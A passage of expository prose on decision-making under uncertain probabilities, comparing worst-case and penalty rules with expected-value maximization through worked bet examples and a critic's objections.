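A critic could say that these rules only disguise pessimistic probabilities. Refusing the bet makes sense for anyone who puts the chance of loss above 0.13, so an agent worried that the chance is that high should change its probabilities and keep maximizing expected value.

No single probability explains everything a cautious agent does. Suppose the agent thinks the chance of loss is between 0.05 and 0.2, and it can take either side of the bet or decline both for zero. The original bet is worth −2 at worst and the reverse is worth −7 at worst, so an agent following the worst-case rule declines both. An agent with a single probability would find at least one side worth taking, unless that probability was exactly one in six, when both would be worth zero.

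People disagree about whether it is irrational to decline both sides of a bet. A standard argument for single probabilities assumes that the agent must always be ready to take one side of any bet. Binmore calls this assumption very strong and wonders whether any financier or industrialist has ever felt bound by it.

The critic has a better case against the penalty rule with a single reference model. That rule ranks actions exactly as an agent would if it trusted the model completely but disliked risk, and valued each result *v* at −*e*^(−*v*/λ). The two agents would make the same choices at any one time, but they should respond differently to evidence. An agent that doubts its model has reason to become bolder as a good record accumulates, while one that simply dislikes risk does not.

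The critic can also ask how the agent knows that its caution is worthwhile. If the chance of loss is either 0.1 or 0.2, refusing the bet is better on average only if the higher figure has a probability above one in three. An agent that can judge this probability could maximize expected value instead. Otherwise, it may still prefer the cautious rule, but without knowing whether caution will leave it better off on average.
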